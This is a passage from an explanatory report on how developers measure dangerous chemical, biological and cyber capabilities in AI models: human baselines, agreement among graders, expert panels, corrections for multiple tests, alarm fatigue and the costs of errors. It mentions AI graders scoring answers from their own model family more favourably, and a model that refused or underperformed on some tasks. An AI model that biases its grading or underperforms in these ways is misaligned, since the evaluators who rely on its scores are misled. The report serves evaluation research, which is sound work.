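*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A developer that uses a human baseline should report the number of people, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. It should also describe any differences between the human test and the model's, the time limit, the tools people could use, how it motivated them and how long they spent. Ideally, it should use a power calculation to choose the size of the group. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that developers should pilot a test and calibrate its baselines before running it.

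*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three company reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that the companies supplied many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it by fully describing a weak baseline.

When testing people is too costly, illegal or uninformative, McCaslin and colleagues accept other reference points. One is a more capable model already in use, but they warn that this can cause "ratcheting", in which each model looks acceptable beside the last one while the absolute level of ability keeps rising. They prefer asking experts to set the reference point, for example by a Delphi process, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's.

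OpenAI does something similar for its Critical threshold in biology. It chose cutoffs for three new prediction tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes setting such cutoffs as "difficult". Astra scored well below all three. For example, its best result on a test of which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells was 0.45, against a cutoff of 0.75, so the experts could have been very wrong without changing the result.

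An absolute cutoff does not depend on who took a test, and it does not rise as people start using AI, but the choice of cutoff is itself uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI both use data from Dyno to test whether a model can predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble. Anthropic's cutoff is the score of a simple, freely available protein model, which Mythos 5.1 beat. On OpenAI's version, the simple model scores 0.288 and the cutoff is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, so it fell short, but it would have passed easily if OpenAI had used the simple model's score as its cutoff, as Anthropic did. The two versions differ in their data and scoring, so the scores do not show which company's model is better at the task.

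The most defensible approach is to test enough people under good conditions, use a percentile or the average of their scores rather than the top score, and fix that number before any model takes the test. The fixed number still has sampling error, which becomes a systematic error shared by every later comparison. If the 36 virologists happened to be a weak group, 22.1% is too low for every model that Anthropic measures against it, and testing more models will not reveal the mistake.

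## How far do expert graders agree?

A draft plan for acquiring a weapon has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice exam, so an expert has to mark it, and a second expert might mark it differently. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which graders who judge the same work independently give it the same marks. If it is low, a model's score depends partly on who marked its answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

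The simplest measure is the share of marks on which two graders agree, but graders who marked at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 80% of plans and each passes 30% of them. If their marks were unrelated, they would both pass 9% of plans (0.3 × 0.3) and both fail 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When one of these graders passes a plan, the other fails it a third of the time.

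Raw agreement is especially misleading when passes are rare, as they are on tests where nearly every plan has a fatal flaw. If each grader passes 5% of plans and they agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47, and each grader fails half of the plans the other passes.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing marks, and it can weight disagreements by how far apart the marks are. The version for numerical ratings squares the gap, so a 3 against a 0 counts nine times as much as a 3 against a 2.

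The intraclass correlation, used earlier for repeated attempts at the same task, also applies to graders. Here it is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work, with the rest coming from the graders. One version is unaffected by a grader who is always 10 points harsher than the others, because that grader still ranks the work in the same order. Another version counts the 10-point gap as disagreement. A developer comparing a score with a fixed threshold needs the second version, because 10 points can move the score across the threshold.

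### How well experts agree in practice

Even with written rubrics, agreement is often moderate. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers independently marked models' answers to security questions. Their kappa was 0.41 on 237 answers to questions from an introductory course and 0.42 on 365 answers to questions from another dataset. A senior colleague settled the differences.

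Experts seem to agree more on specific questions than on overall judgements, and deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is closer to an overall judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who assessed papers on microbes and cancer disagreed completely on 7.7% of the multiple-choice items and 19.8% of the rating-scale items. On the rating scales, complete disagreement was most common for the overall score on whether a microbe causes cancer and for the paper's reliability. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and most of the other ratings were within one step of each other.

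Random marking errors also bias a score. If two graders agree on 80% of answers, and their errors are independent and equally likely on right and wrong answers, each is wrong about 11% of the time. A strong model gives more right answers than wrong ones, so graders tend to mark more answers down than up, which lowers its score much as wrong answer keys do. Under these assumptions, a model that is right 85% of the time would average 77% with one grader and fall below an 80% threshold. With a majority vote of three graders, it would average 83%.

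Human grading was also why Anthropic considered its 33 questions about biological weapons unreliable. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it reported that the model had beaten experts on 17 of the questions, but its report on Claude Opus 4 gives Sonnet 3.7 a score of 18. Opus 4 scored 17, so it either matched Sonnet 3.7 or did one question worse, depending on which report one uses.

It is hard to know how reliable the grading is on most other tests of dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the methods and results of many biological evaluations as very opaque. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should state how many graders marked each answer, whether the graders knew if a person or a model had written it, and how disagreements were settled, and should report an agreement statistic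 such as kappa or alpha.

### Adding graders

Averaging several graders' marks makes them more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

reliability of k graders = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader, for example an intraclass correlation. If r is 0.5, three graders have a reliability of 1.5/2, or 0.75.

| One grader | Three graders | Five graders | Ten graders |
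|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Extra graders can be a cheap way to improve a small uplift trial. If one grader's reliability is 0.5, grading error adds as much variance to the marks as the differences between the plans do. Having three graders mark every plan would cut the total variance by a third, making the group's average as precise as if the trial had 50% more participants. This assumes grading errors are independent from plan to plan.

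The formula also assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If every grader is 8 points too generous, the average will be 8 points too high however many graders there are. Agreement statistics don't reveal this, because graders who share a bias agree with each other.

Such a bias is plausible in tests of weapons expertise. Several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it helped most where the user knew least, and one warned that this might be partly because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. If so, a panel of biologists working outside their specialities could agree on a rating that is too high. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of its dose and yield figures were guesses, and Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors.

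### Changing the rubric

Graders' marks also depend on the rubric. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its planning trial. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. In May 2025 Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53× for the same model under an updated rubric from Deloitte.

The new rubric lowered the ratio by 27%. On that rubric the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 11% higher than Sonnet 3.7. The 2.8× threshold stayed the same because it came from an analysis of real-world risk, not from the rubric. If the old rubric had raised every ratio by the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5× instead of 2.53×, well above the threshold, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3× instead of 1.70×, still below it. This conversion is rough and is not Anthropic's, and a new rubric may not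 affect every group's plans equally.

The new rubric may well be better than the old one, but outsiders cannot judge because Anthropic doesn't explain what Deloitte changed. A developer that revises a rubric should mark some old plans with both versions and check whether the threshold still makes sense. Anthropic did part of this by reporting Sonnet 3.7's revised figure.

A rubric can also reward a style of answer, so graders who follow it perfectly can all give a lower score to an equally capable model that answers in a different style. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the two long virology tasks, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, and did not believe that Mythos 5 was less capable.

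### Three chemists

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate how much it had helped them. The ratings ran from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches
- 1: comparable to a junior specialist
- 2: saves an expert meaningful time
- 3: comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist
- 4: rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's

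Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. No expert gave it a 4, the level of expertise that the higher biology and chemistry threshold concerns.

If the first two chemists' ratings count as 3s, the panel's median is 3 and its mean is 2. If one of those two chemists had also given a 0, the median would have been 0. With so few ratings, the median can depend on one person.

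In April 2026 Anthropic published a rule for combining such ratings. It would treat a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal for the lower threshold. For the higher threshold, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview on biology and none gave it a 4, but only two tested it on chemistry. If the rule were applied to a panel of three chemists alone, all three would have to give a 4.

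An outside review in September 2026 agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 but criticised the evidence, which may have come from fewer than ten experts. Panel size matters even when nobody gives a 4. If the panel is a random sample of qualified experts, the formula for repeated failures gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the share of such experts who would give a 4.

| Experts, none giving a 4 | Largest share who might give a 4 |
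|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 12 | 22% |

By this calculation, if no one on a panel gives a 4, the panel needs at least eight experts to rule out that a third of all such experts would give one, so three chemists are far too few. In practice, experts are also not a random sample, since a company tends to recruit people it already knows or can reach.

### What to do with the dissenter

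The median gives the same result whether the third chemist's rating is 0 or 2. It would also stay at 2 if one expert gave a 4 and everyone else gave a 2, which could lead to a missed crossing. Using the highest rating avoids that problem but causes more false alarms as the panel grows. If each expert independently has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 4, at least one will do so 14% of the time in a panel of three and 46% of the time in a panel of twelve.

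A high rating is also easier to check than a low one. An expert who gives a 4 can point to the insight that earned it, and other experts can judge whether it was rare. A 0 shows only that one person got nothing useful out of the model in those sessions. The scenario may have been unsuitable, or the person may not have been used to working with AI. Anthropic reports that even the version without safeguards refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. It had also found that, on scientific tasks, users got more from Mythos 5 if they had more expertise or were better at drawing out its abilities. A single 0 should therefore not cancel out two ratings of 3.

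But the third chemist may have been the only one to notice that the model's advice was wrong. The developer needs to find out why the ratings differ, and a formula for combining them cannot do that. McCaslin and colleagues warn that majority voting can suppress legitimate dissent and that a single decision maker can have too much influence. In one of their examples, three graders discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and drop the question if they still disagree. Dropping those questions would be a mistake when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they may be the cases closest to it.

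It would be better for experts to record their ratings independently, read each other's conversations with the model, discuss them, and then rate again. The developer should publish both sets of ratings, because people may give way to a senior colleague in the discussion. This procedure would also fix a flaw in the Mythos 5.1 exercise, where each expert rated a scenario they had developed, so a difference between two ratings could come from the scenarios as much as from the experts' standards. Agreement statistics can be calculated only if at least some of the experts rate the same work.

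Reading conversations takes less of an expert's time than conducting them, which matters because few people can recognise advice of the quality that the higher threshold concerns. The September review recommended recruiting more experts but warned that slow, subjective evaluations may become impractical as models improve faster.

### Plans that graders could not tell apart

In another exercise, five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that the generalists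 had largely overcome their lack of specialist expertise.

Another possible explanation is that the graders or the rubric were not sensitive enough to detect the difference. A grader guessing which two of the five teams were specialists would be right one time in ten, so even a perfect sorting would not have been statistically significant. In an earlier version with Mythos 5, which Anthropic called its strongest single signal for the higher threshold, two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. If the type of team made no difference, the generalists would do at least that well 20% of the time.

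Insensitive grading makes a false alarm more likely in this exercise, because generalists look like specialists. In an ordinary uplift trial, it makes people with the model look like people without it, so the developer is more likely to miss a crossing. To check whether the grading is sensitive enough, a developer can include plans that specialists and generalists wrote without AI. If graders can tell those apart but not the AI-assisted ones, the model probably did close the gap.

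### AI graders

AI graders are cheap and can mark thousands of answers, but developers first have to compare them with experts. For *LabCompiler* (2026), a framework for carrying out laboratory work from imperfect protocols, eight experts marked a sample of the models' answers to check the AI graders. Two experts marked each answer without knowing which model had written it or what marks the AI graders had given it. The experts' average scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the AI graders' averages on every task.

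An AI grader and an expert can have similar averages and still disagree about individual answers. If each passes half the answers, their averages are identical even if they agree on only half of all the answers, which is a kappa of 0. The AI grader's average may be good enough for comparing today's models with a threshold, but the grader's errors may not cancel out for the next model, whose answers may look different.

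*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared AI graders with people, item by item, on reports written by AI research agents. Their agreement on pass-or-fail marks was 0.72 to 0.76 in macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each mark and averages the results. The best agreement between people was at least 0.12 higher. When graders could also give partial credit, agreement between AI graders and people fell to 0.53 to 0.57. Part of the drop comes from the third option, since random marking would score about 0.5 with two equally common marks and 0.33 with three. Even so, simple criteria seem to make AI grading more reliable.

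*HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy and security advice, tuned its AI grader by revising the descriptions of its criteria until the grader's match with human scores stopped improving. This makes the grader better, but the final match will overstate how well it does on new answers unless the researchers check it on answers they did not use for tuning. The human scores were also not fully independent, because one researcher marked each answer and a second reviewed that mark.

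Running the same AI grader several times reduces random variation but does not remove the grader's consistent biases. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. If a company used its own model to grade a test of dangerous capabilities, this bias would inflate its models' scores and cause false alarms. Grading the same answers with another company's model would help reveal the bias, and experts could then spend their limited time on the answers where the two graders disagree.

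## What happens when many warning signs are watched at once?

Developers rarely judge a model on one test. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran three automated tests of how well the model could help with known biological weapons, two for novel ones, and several exercises with human experts. A test becomes a warning sign, or indicator, when the developer chooses a cutoff and treats a score past it as a reason for concern. Each indicator is sometimes wrong, and how often the set as a whole is wrong depends on how the developer combines them.

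### Any one, or all of them

If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless model has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of tripping none of them. A developer that raises the alarm whenever any of them trips will therefore raise a false alarm for about 64% of harmless models.

Requiring every indicator to trip causes the opposite error, a missed crossing. If a model has crossed the threshold and each of five independent indicators has a 90% chance of tripping, all five will trip only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. The developer would then miss 41% of crossings, compared with 10% if it relied on a single indicator.

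The next table shows the rules between these extremes for five independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% sensitivity.

| Alarm if the model trips | False alarms | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 23% | 0.001% |
| at least two | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| at least three | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| at least four | 0.003% | 8% |
| all five | under 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring two or three indicators works much better here than requiring just one or all of them. Anthropic's DNA-design test nevertheless requires all of them. Even to reach its lower level of concern, a model must meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens using the same method, for a total of 50 conditions. If the conditions were independent, a model that met each one 98% of the time would meet all 50 in only 36% of its tests.

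### Indicators that go wrong together

Errors in real indicators are correlated, because the same testers run the same model with similar prompts. If the errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 indicators falls from 64% to about 34%, and the share of crossings that trip all five indicators rises from 59% to about 71%. With perfect correlation, the figures would be 5% and 90%, the same as for a single indicator.

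Correlation also removes much of the protection that extra indicators seem to give. Under the any-one rule, five independent indicators would all miss a crossing once in 100,000 times. With a correlation of 0.5, they would all miss it about once in 170 times. An elicitation gap is a likely cause of such correlation, since testers who fail to draw out a model's ability on one test will probably fail on the others. Ten tests that find no crossing are therefore much weaker evidence of safety when they are correlated than when they are independent.

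### Three corrections

Statisticians usually control compounding by making each test stricter. Suppose a developer calculates a P value for each of five indicators. Each P value is the chance of a score at least as high as the one observed if the model were below that indicator's line. The P values in this example are invented.

| Indicator | P value | Uncorrected limit | Bonferroni limit | Rising limit |
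|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, A, B, C and D all raise alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the limit is 0.01 and no indicator raises an alarm. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated.

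The Simes test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure both sort the P values and compare the smallest with 1 × 0.05/5, the next with 2 × 0.05/5, and so on. The Simes test raises one alarm for the whole set if any P value is at or below its limit. B and C are below theirs, so the developer concludes that the model is above the line on at least one indicator. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) explains that the test can detect a real effect somewhere in a group without locating it, and that its guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive correlation.

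Benjamini-Hochberg finds the last P value within its limit, which is C's, and flags C and the indicators above it, A and B, even though A's P value exceeds its own limit. This method controls the false discovery rate, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes informally as false alarms divided by total alarms. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the method to researchers who run many tests and report which ones were significant. The Simes test is a closer fit for a developer deciding about one threshold, because it tests whether there is a real effect anywhere in the set.

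### Whether to correct at all

Correcting for multiple tests makes real crossings harder to detect. If a test has 80% power at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction across 20 tests cuts its power to about 37%. A milder correction helps only a little. In simulated AI evaluations with right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that Bonferroni detected a true effect 21% of the time and Benjamini-Hochberg 26%.

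Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons in uplift studies because strict ones, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks. They ask researchers to report raw and corrected P values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, however, provide Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because making a test stricter has opposite effects in the two cases. In an uplift study, a stricter test raises fewer alarms and misses more crossings, but a stricter version of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test clears fewer models. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 straight failures for one ability, but 597 for each of 20 abilities if the developer wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them. Both proposals reduce missed crossings, but they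 lead to more false alarms or require more testing.

A developer can skip the correction when all the tests bear on a single threshold and the developer clears the model only if every result supports doing so. A model that is dangerous on any one of the tests then has at most a 5% chance of being cleared. The correction matters when the developer makes separate claims, such as one for biology and another for cyberattacks.

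When an indicator's raw and corrected P values lead to different conclusions, reporting both still leaves open how to respond. Indicator A, for example, has a P value of 0.012 before Bonferroni correction and 0.06 after it. Since a missed crossing is the worse error, it makes sense to treat A as a reason for further testing.

### The same tests, release after release

The chance of error also compounds over time. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, and then the version it plans to release. It published a system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and four more by 1 September, the last for Mythos 5.1. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may omit expensive work such as uplift trials.

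Suppose a developer runs 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, on five harmless releases. It should expect five false alarms and has a 0.6% chance of getting none. In practice the errors will often repeat, because successive models face the same questions and rubrics. A faulty indicator may trip for every release, and the repeated alarms could easily look like confirmation that the warning is real.

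Repeating the tests also gives the developer another chance to catch a crossing it missed. If one round catches a given crossing 60% of the time, two independent rounds will catch it 84% of the time. But the model may already be in use by the second round.

One remedy is to set a single alarm level for the whole sequence of tests, as *E-valuator* (2025) does for checks on AI agents. The method records the highest score in each of many sequences in which nothing is wrong, then sets the alarm level so that only 5% of those highest scores exceed it. A developer with a few releases a year has too few such sequences and cannot be sure that its past models were below the threshold, so it would have to simulate the sequences.

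### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Frequent false alarms can also change how people respond to true ones. Hospital researchers call this alarm fatigue and have far more data on it than anyone has for AI. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

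The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes the harm in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). It received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. The commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor. Staff had inappropriately turned alarms off in 36 cases, but in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, so some of the deaths came from too few alarms. The commission also warns that reporting is voluntary and that the figures don't measure how common such events are.

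Staff may still respond quickly to the most serious alarms when there are many others. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. The median response took 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour, compared with about every five for low-severity alarms.

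Removing alarms has its own risk. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 Australian wards to reduce or eliminate alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Managers and clinicians decided beforehand that they would accept at most two extra falls per 1,000 bed days. The upper confidence limit for the increase in falls was 2.00 with reduced use, just inside that margin, and 3.68 with elimination, so the trial could not show that removing every alarm was safe.

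Reviews disagree about how well hospitals can reduce alarm fatigue. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, which covers 69 publications, found strong evidence that software can help, though most of that work concerned technically false alarms. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that benefits varied across studies, with little direct evidence of lasting improvement.

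### Indicators that every new model trips

The nearest counterpart in AI is an indicator that every new model trips. Developers call such an indicator saturated and stop relying on it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, so the company based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the same model, quotes Anthropic as writing that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in cybersecurity.

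This is only weak evidence of alarm fatigue. The examples come from one company's published documents, and no study seems to have tested whether reviewers respond less to an indicator after it has tripped many times. Developers also see perhaps dozens of tripped indicators a year, far fewer than the hundreds of alarms a nurse may hear in a day. The examples may also have a harmless explanation, since Anthropic states that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place, and in that case another alarm would change nothing.

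Most hospital alarms are false, but a saturated AI test may be tripping because models really have become more capable. Retiring it may mean discarding a true alarm, which makes the AI case more worrying. Anthropic called its influence-campaign test inconclusive, and it is building a replacement and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime, which is better than only dropping the test.

Retiring a test can leave a gap that delays the next alarm. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models repeated testing of a system whose abilities grow. When the tests detect few dangers above a certain level, the estimate falls further and further below the system's true ability, and the tests detect a threshold crossing late, if at all.

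### Tiers, combined scores and fixed rules

Tiered alerts keep an early warning from having the same consequences as a determination that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Google DeepMind (2025, updated April 2026) describes Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical Capability Levels in its safety framework. The framework also has alert thresholds. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

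The number of tripped indicators can define the tiers. With 20 independent indicators at 5% each, a harmless model trips two or more 26% of the time, three or more 7.5% of the time, and four or more 1.6% of the time. A developer could run more tests after two and presume a crossing after four. But a lower tier can fill with noise. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 94% of blood-oxygen alarms in one unit were in the lower tier, and two-thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them.

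Combining indicators into one score works well if they all measure the same ability. For example, five independent indicators might each catch a crossing only 40% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Raising an alarm when any one of them passes its Bonferroni-corrected threshold catches about 62% of crossings. Raising an alarm when their average score passes a single threshold catches about 93%, with the same 5% overall chance of a false alarm.

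If only one of the five abilities is dangerous, averaging weakens the evidence for it. Suppose the indicator for that ability would detect the crossing 90% of the time on its own, and the model is unremarkable on the other four. The average then detects the crossing about 37% of the time, and the corrected any-one rule about 74%. Averaging therefore suits several tests of the same skill, while an any-one rule suits indicators of separate routes to harm.

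A developer can calculate a rule's error rates only if it fixes the rule before seeing the scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* notes that when analysts choose the measure, the cutoff or the subset after seeing the data, they are in effect running many more tests than they report. A correction applied afterwards doesn't solve this. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects for eight comparisons, but acknowledges that the researchers chose those eight after the results were available.

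*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems that support medical decisions, applies a fixed rule to eight criteria, using a step-by-step version of the Bonferroni correction. A system fails a criterion only if the whole confidence interval is on the wrong side of the threshold and the result remains statistically significant after the correction. If the interval includes the threshold, or the two checks disagree, the verdict is "inconclusive". This keeps the correction from turning a near failure into a pass.

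Developers' decisions have been less formal. OpenAI based its August 2026 announcement about Astra on several test results and expert assessments. Such judgement can account for evidence that no formula anticipated, but nobody can calculate how often it will raise a false alarm or miss a crossing.

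## What does each kind of error cost, and who pays?

When a developer chooses a cutoff, confidence level or correction for multiple tests, it is also choosing how to trade missed crossings against false alarms. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. A developer that borrows those figures accepts a chance of missing a crossing that is four times its chance of a false alarm, regardless of how much harm each error would do.

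### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued from it as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
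4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Making value judgements is therefore part of a scientist's work.

Rudner compares a factory checking a drug for a lethal ingredient with one checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. The drug factory should demand much more confidence. In statistics, choosing a confidence level involves a value judgement. A developer that requires 95% confidence both that a model cannot help build a weapon and that it summarises emails better than a rival treats a mistake about either claim as equally bad.

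Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Someone who tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether it is for children or for pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so any single verdict would be wrong for one of the two uses. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave each user to decide. Rudner had already objected that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view.

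Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed that scientists make value judgements before they can report a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists dosed rats with dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the last occasion, seven experts settled the slides they disagreed about by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless may make dioxin look safer than it is, which could harm public health, while one who calls them all cancerous may burden industry with needless regulation. A regulator who sees only the final tumour rate cannot tell how the pathologist classified the borderline slides.

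Evaluators of AI models make the same kind of choice when they mark a doubtful protocol as a pass or decide which training snapshot's score to report. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends and company leaders decide, which resembles Jeffrey's division of labour. This keeps the value judgement with the leaders only if evaluators also tell them how they settled borderline cases.

In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) dispute this argument. They hold that science can set its standards of evidence on scientific grounds alone, and that letting social values influence those standards invites wishful thinking. They treat judging the evidence as separate from deciding how to act on it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. On either view, the costs of error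 belong in a determination, because it triggers safeguards and is therefore a decision about how to act. The warning about wishful thinking applies especially to a company testing its own product.

### What a missed crossing costs

After a missed crossing, a model runs with weaker safeguards than it needs. The result is the extra harm people do with it until someone corrects the error, plus any harm that continues afterwards.

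Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as the common basis for misuse thresholds, so that outsiders can compare companies. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The total harm that AI adds is the sum of the estimates for each type, multiplied by a factor for how widely the model is available.

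For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful and each success costing $4 million, for a total of $100 billion a year. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, of which 60% would succeed. The 60% comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 tries. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year, counting only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion a year.

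Adding up ten types of attack gives the totals below.

| Who can use the model | Exposure relative to public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading its weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| The company's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

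Anterola and colleagues warn against using these numbers for release decisions without independent validation. The exposure factors are their own guesses. The baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the figures for the ten types to add up to it. A second method puts the success rate at 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. About three quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks. Defenders also use AI against these attacks, but the calculation leaves out any help it gives them. The authors are firm only that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, wherever the baseline lies in its range.

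They give no figure for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero in the historical record, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties. Expert estimates are the only substitute. No single published exercise yet covers every stage of an attack, gives a probability for each stage, starts from an explicit baseline and is accepted across companies. The cost of a missed crossing is therefore least certain for biological weapons, where it could also be highest.

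They do describe how the calculation would work. An attacker has to get through six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and P is the product of the chances of passing each one. A model that raised the chance of passing the planning stage from 50% to 100% would double P. If attackers nearly always fail at the laboratory stages, P would still be small, which they find somewhat reassuring. But expected harm would also double, which matters if one success could cause deaths on the scale of a pandemic. P may also not stay small, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are making the later stages easier.

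### Whether the error can be undone

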